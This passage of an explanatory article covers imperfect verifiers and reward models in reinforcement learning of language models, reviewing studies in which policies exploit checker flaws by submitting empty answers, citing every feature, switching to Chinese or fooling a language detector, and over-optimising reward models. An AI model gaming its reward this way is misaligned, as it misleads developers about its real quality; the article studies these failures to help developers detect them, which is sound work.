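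These results are somewhat too optimistic as a general guide. Plesner and colleagues applied their noise to whole groups of answers at a time. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same study, flipping only 10 per cent of individual answers lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. In the MATH-500 study, a Llama model collapsed when the researchers flipped 30 per cent of questions, although J was still 0.4. In experiments by Rad and colleagues, false positives also did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Clean rewards led to a score of 20.8. At a J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

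More computing power doesn't necessarily make up the loss either. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics with controlled noise, and the gap in accuracy persisted even when the models had more attempts at each question. One possible reason, which Gupta and Joshi point out, is that a penalty for drifting from the starting model makes training settle at a level that depends on J, so even unlimited training would not close the gap.

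A model's improvement also doesn't prove that its reward is informative. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards, with a J of 0, raised a Qwen maths model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Other model families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but the Qwen model could reproduce more than half of the test problems from their opening words, so it had probably seen them before.

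### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

J describes a checker's errors on one set of answers, and training changes the answers. Suppose a checker accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers and makes no other mistakes, so its J is 0.99. If the wrong answers it accepts share a feature that the model can easily produce, training makes that feature more common. Once every wrong answer has it, the false positive rate is 100 per cent and J is 0, although the checker is the same.

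Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums with several decimal numbers. They started with a perfect checker and added one kind of error to it for each training run, so they could track the model's true accuracy throughout. With no errors added, accuracy reached 85.6 per cent.

| Error built into the checker | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Slower learning, usually with similar final accuracy |
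| Rejecting right answers in a common format | Slower learning, with similar final accuracy |
| Accepting wrong answers near the right one | Stalled below the level for clean training |
| Accepting any answer with a chosen word that suits sound working | Stalled at 64.3 per cent |
| Accepting any answer with a chosen word that goes with poor working | Fell to 0.6 per cent |

Accuracy stalls because the model soon learns to give answers that always pass, which leaves no differences in score within a group for it to learn from. Accuracy collapses if the rewarded behaviour also replaces correct working.

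Egashira and colleagues measure the difference by the average true advantage of answers that have the feature. Suppose right answers have a true advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If 70 per cent of the answers with the feature are right, the average is +0.4, and rewarding the feature partly rewards good work. If only 20 per cent are right, the average is −0.6. Features with a negative average caused collapse when they were common at the start. When they were rare, they faded because the model seldom produced them and correct answers received more reward.

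A checker with a lower error rate can do more damage. When the checker accepted answers within a margin on either side of the right one, training stalled. The researchers then removed half of the margin, so that the checker accepted errors in only one direction. This produced fewer false positives at the start but worse results, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently. A developer who uses a numerical tolerance should therefore check its direction as well as its width.

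J can also underestimate how much a model will learn. In another run the checker rejected every right answer in English, which put the false negative rate near 100 per cent and J near 0. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. The other model learned to write English that the language detector misclassified. Both learned the arithmetic, but a shop would not want its assistant to switch to Chinese to get past a faulty checker.

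Using the perfect checker for one training step in ten mostly fixed the stalled runs, but preventing collapse required using it for half of the steps. In most cases the model kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct work.

Egashira and colleagues chose these errors deliberately, and ordinary faults may be harder for a model to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on short Python problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on stricter tests by only 0.2, and that wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. The gaps in the tests differed between problems, so the model may have had no single way of exploiting them to learn. Even so, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. These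 programs were concentrated in problems that a developer could identify beforehand, and repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found that models exploited a fault in a checker. A language model had to explain why a set of rules allowed or blocked a software agent's action. The researchers could calculate exactly which features of the request mattered, because there were only 124,416 possible requests. One of their imperfect checkers tested whether the reasons in an explanation were sufficient for the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model trained with this checker learned to cite almost every feature of the request. Its score from the checker reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact check instead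 raised the true score to 0.871.

Random noise in the same experiment only weakened the improvement. The researchers could also predict the type of failure before training. They showed each checker pairs of explanations and recorded how often it preferred the worse one and whether its scores were generally too high or too low. The checker that ignored irrelevant reasons preferred the worse explanation 20.8 per cent of the time, and its scores were too high. The audit did not reliably predict the size of the damage, and the study covers only one narrow task and small models.

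### A more accurate checker can train a worse model

The best evidence from mathematics comes from Huang and colleagues, who compared checkers on fixed answers and then used them in training. Over 99 per cent of the answers the rules accepted were correct, but the rules accepted only 86 per cent of correct answers on average. They accepted a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models and on harder questions, and only 78 per cent on one dataset. A rule that is adequate at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers as the model improves.

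To recover some of these answers, the researchers built a hybrid checker that applied the rule first and used a small language model to recheck only the answers the rule rejected. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the rule alone averaged 55.0 per cent on six maths benchmarks, and one trained with the hybrid averaged 57.3 per cent. Training with the hybrid took 25.7 per cent longer, but training for longer with the rule alone did not close the 2.3-point gap.

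Fine-tuning the small language model to check answers better improved its performance on answers that the rule had rejected. The share of right answers it recovered rose from 49 to 62 per cent, and the share of its acceptances that were correct rose from 68 to 73 per cent. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned checker peaked at only 55.6 per cent.

To find the reason, the researchers had GPT-4o mark 1,000 answers at each checkpoint. They had first confirmed that its marks closely matched those of two people. The training reward and GPT-4o's marks rose together until about step 450. The training reward then jumped, while GPT-4o's marks eventually fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the fine-tuned checker accepted.

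The checker that had not been fine-tuned showed no such failure in training, but it accepted some empty answers in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find this flaw, so a stronger one might exploit it. A different fine-tuned checker, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, was robust both in training and in the separate test. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

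LLM judges can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which 5 of 10 training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly because the policy began submitting empty answers, which the judge rewarded. Training the judge further on such cases prevented these collapses, but a new search still found weaknesses in the improved judge.

### Over-optimised reward models

Researchers studied this problem in reward models before rule-based rewards became common. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and used the gold model to measure true quality.

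At first both scores rose. As optimisation continued, the small model's score kept rising but the gold score levelled off and then fell. The fall followed a regular curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, true quality was approximately

d × (α − β × d) when the reward model picked the best of n replies, and

d × (α − β × log d) in reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, picking the best of 16 replies would give a quality of 0.99, the best of 1,000 would give 1.25, and the best of 60,000 only 1.16. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to results for up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted their results for up to 60,000.

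Random noise alone could not have caused the fall in true quality. If a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise with the same variance as true quality, then under the usual assumptions, replies that score 2 points higher are on average 1 point better. Half of the apparent gain is real, so harder optimisation would still improve true quality. A fall means that the reward model's errors depend on the reply in a way that optimisation can exploit.

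Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem in these experiments. A penalty for drifting away from the starting model did not improve true quality at any given distance from that model, so it had much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the model gets better at earning the reward, even on new prompts, but the reward differs from what the developer wanted. He also describes an early Anthropic experiment with human labels. The researchers split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of these reward models to train the language model. After about 150,000 training samples, the score from that reward model kept rising but the score from the other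 did not.

Methods without a reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, measured by GPT-4's preferences, rose and fell in a similar way with DPO and related methods.

Later work has examined how much preference data can help. According to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

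√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds log M, letting the policy drift further brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. Raising M from 50,000 to 500,000 increases its natural logarithm from 10.8 to 13.1 and the square root by only about 10 per cent. At the dollar a pair assumed earlier, that small gain would cost $450,000. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well, but a reward model supplied those labels too, so the returns on real human labels may differ.

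Retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey.

Training against a reward model that reasons in writing can also make a policy worse. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained two kinds of judge for creative writing. Judges that reasoned before their verdict were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than those that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight settings, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating from a larger gold judge. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's rating fell from a peak of 803 to 501 on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. In another experiment, a reasoning judge taken from partway through its training, with 79.2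 per cent accuracy, provided better rewards than a later version with 82.3 per cent.

This doesn't prove that written reasoning was the cause, because the two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained. The gold judge may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself, since it too gave only verdicts, belonged to the same model family as the others and had supplied the labels they learned from. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings and chose the story from the policy trained with the verdict-only judge in 42 of them, close to an even split. In one of these settings, 94 per cent of that policy's highest-rated stories began with the same line, which a human editor would notice at once.

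### How different must a held-back signal be?

After training, a high score from the training signal is weak evidence of quality, because the model was trained to produce outputs that raise that score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The developer therefore has to keep a separate signal out of training and regularly compare the two. If the training reward rises but the held-back score doesn't, the model is probably exploiting the reward. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, a developer who looked only at the training reward would have seen what appeared to be a sudden success.

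A held-back signal helps only if it doesn't share the training signal's errors. Training separate reward models on two halves of one preference dataset, as Anthropic did, exposes quirks that a model picked up from its own half. But if most raters favour neatly formatted answers, both halves contain that preference and both reward models will learn it. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update similarly passed a live test because both the test and the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings depended on users' immediate reactions.

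Developers often use a second LLM judge, but judges share many errors. If two judges each make mistakes on a share e of outputs, and their errors have a correlation of φ, the chance that the second judge is wrong when the first is wrong is

e + φ × (1 − e)

Suppose each judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors were independent, the held-back judge would repeat 10 per cent of the training judge's mistakes. With the average correlations Kohli measured, it would repeat 45 per cent if the judges came from different companies and 50 per cent if they came from the same one. Training makes this worse, because it moves the policy towards outputs that the training judge gets wrong. Kohli measured the correlations on fixed sets of text, so the share of repeated mistakes could be higher or lower for outputs that a policy has learned to produce.

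A model is a particularly poor checker of its own work. In *Cross-Family Symbolic Verification for Contamination-Robust Selective Prediction on LLM Math Reasoning*, one model wrote both the solutions to MATH-500 problems and the tests for them. The tests falsely accepted answers 13.8 per cent of the time overall, and the rate rose from 1.4 per cent on the easiest problems to 30.8 per cent on the hardest. The paper recommends that a model from another family write the tests after reading only the problem, so that mistakes in the solution can't carry over into the tests.

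A stronger judge that took no part in training may also score outputs too highly. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which policies trained with reasoning judges learned to produce outputs that earned undeservedly high scores from such a judge, known as the gold judge. One policy had a win rate of 89.6 per cent on a creative-writing test. A developer who relied on the gold judge would have wrongly concluded that training had gone extremely well.

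A score can also mislead when its criteria are incomplete. In another study they review, researchers trained policies against medical rubrics. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were wrongly credited grew from 39 to 65 per cent during training. A strong judge prevented that growth, but when other judges compared the answers without a rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent of prompts. The policy had met the listed criteria at the expense of something the rubric left out. Even a perfectly accurate judge kept out of training would have missed this if it used the same rubric.

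If an LLM judge provides the reward, the held-back signal should therefore be of a different kind where possible. The shop could train its assistant on a judge's scores for explanations, then use a program to check whether the promised refunds exist and ask people to rate a random sample of replies. The sample doesn't have to be very large. If the approval rate fell from 78 per cent before training to 68 per cent afterwards, rating 300 replies from each version would show a statistically significant drop about four times in five. The raters should judge the whole reply without seeing the judge's rubric or scores; otherwise, they may overlook whatever the rubric omits.

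A held-back signal gradually loses its independence when it guides repeated choices, as any test does, though a few dozen choices weaken that independence far less than millions of scored answers would. A developer who uses the signal often should keep another set of human labels untouched until the final release decision.
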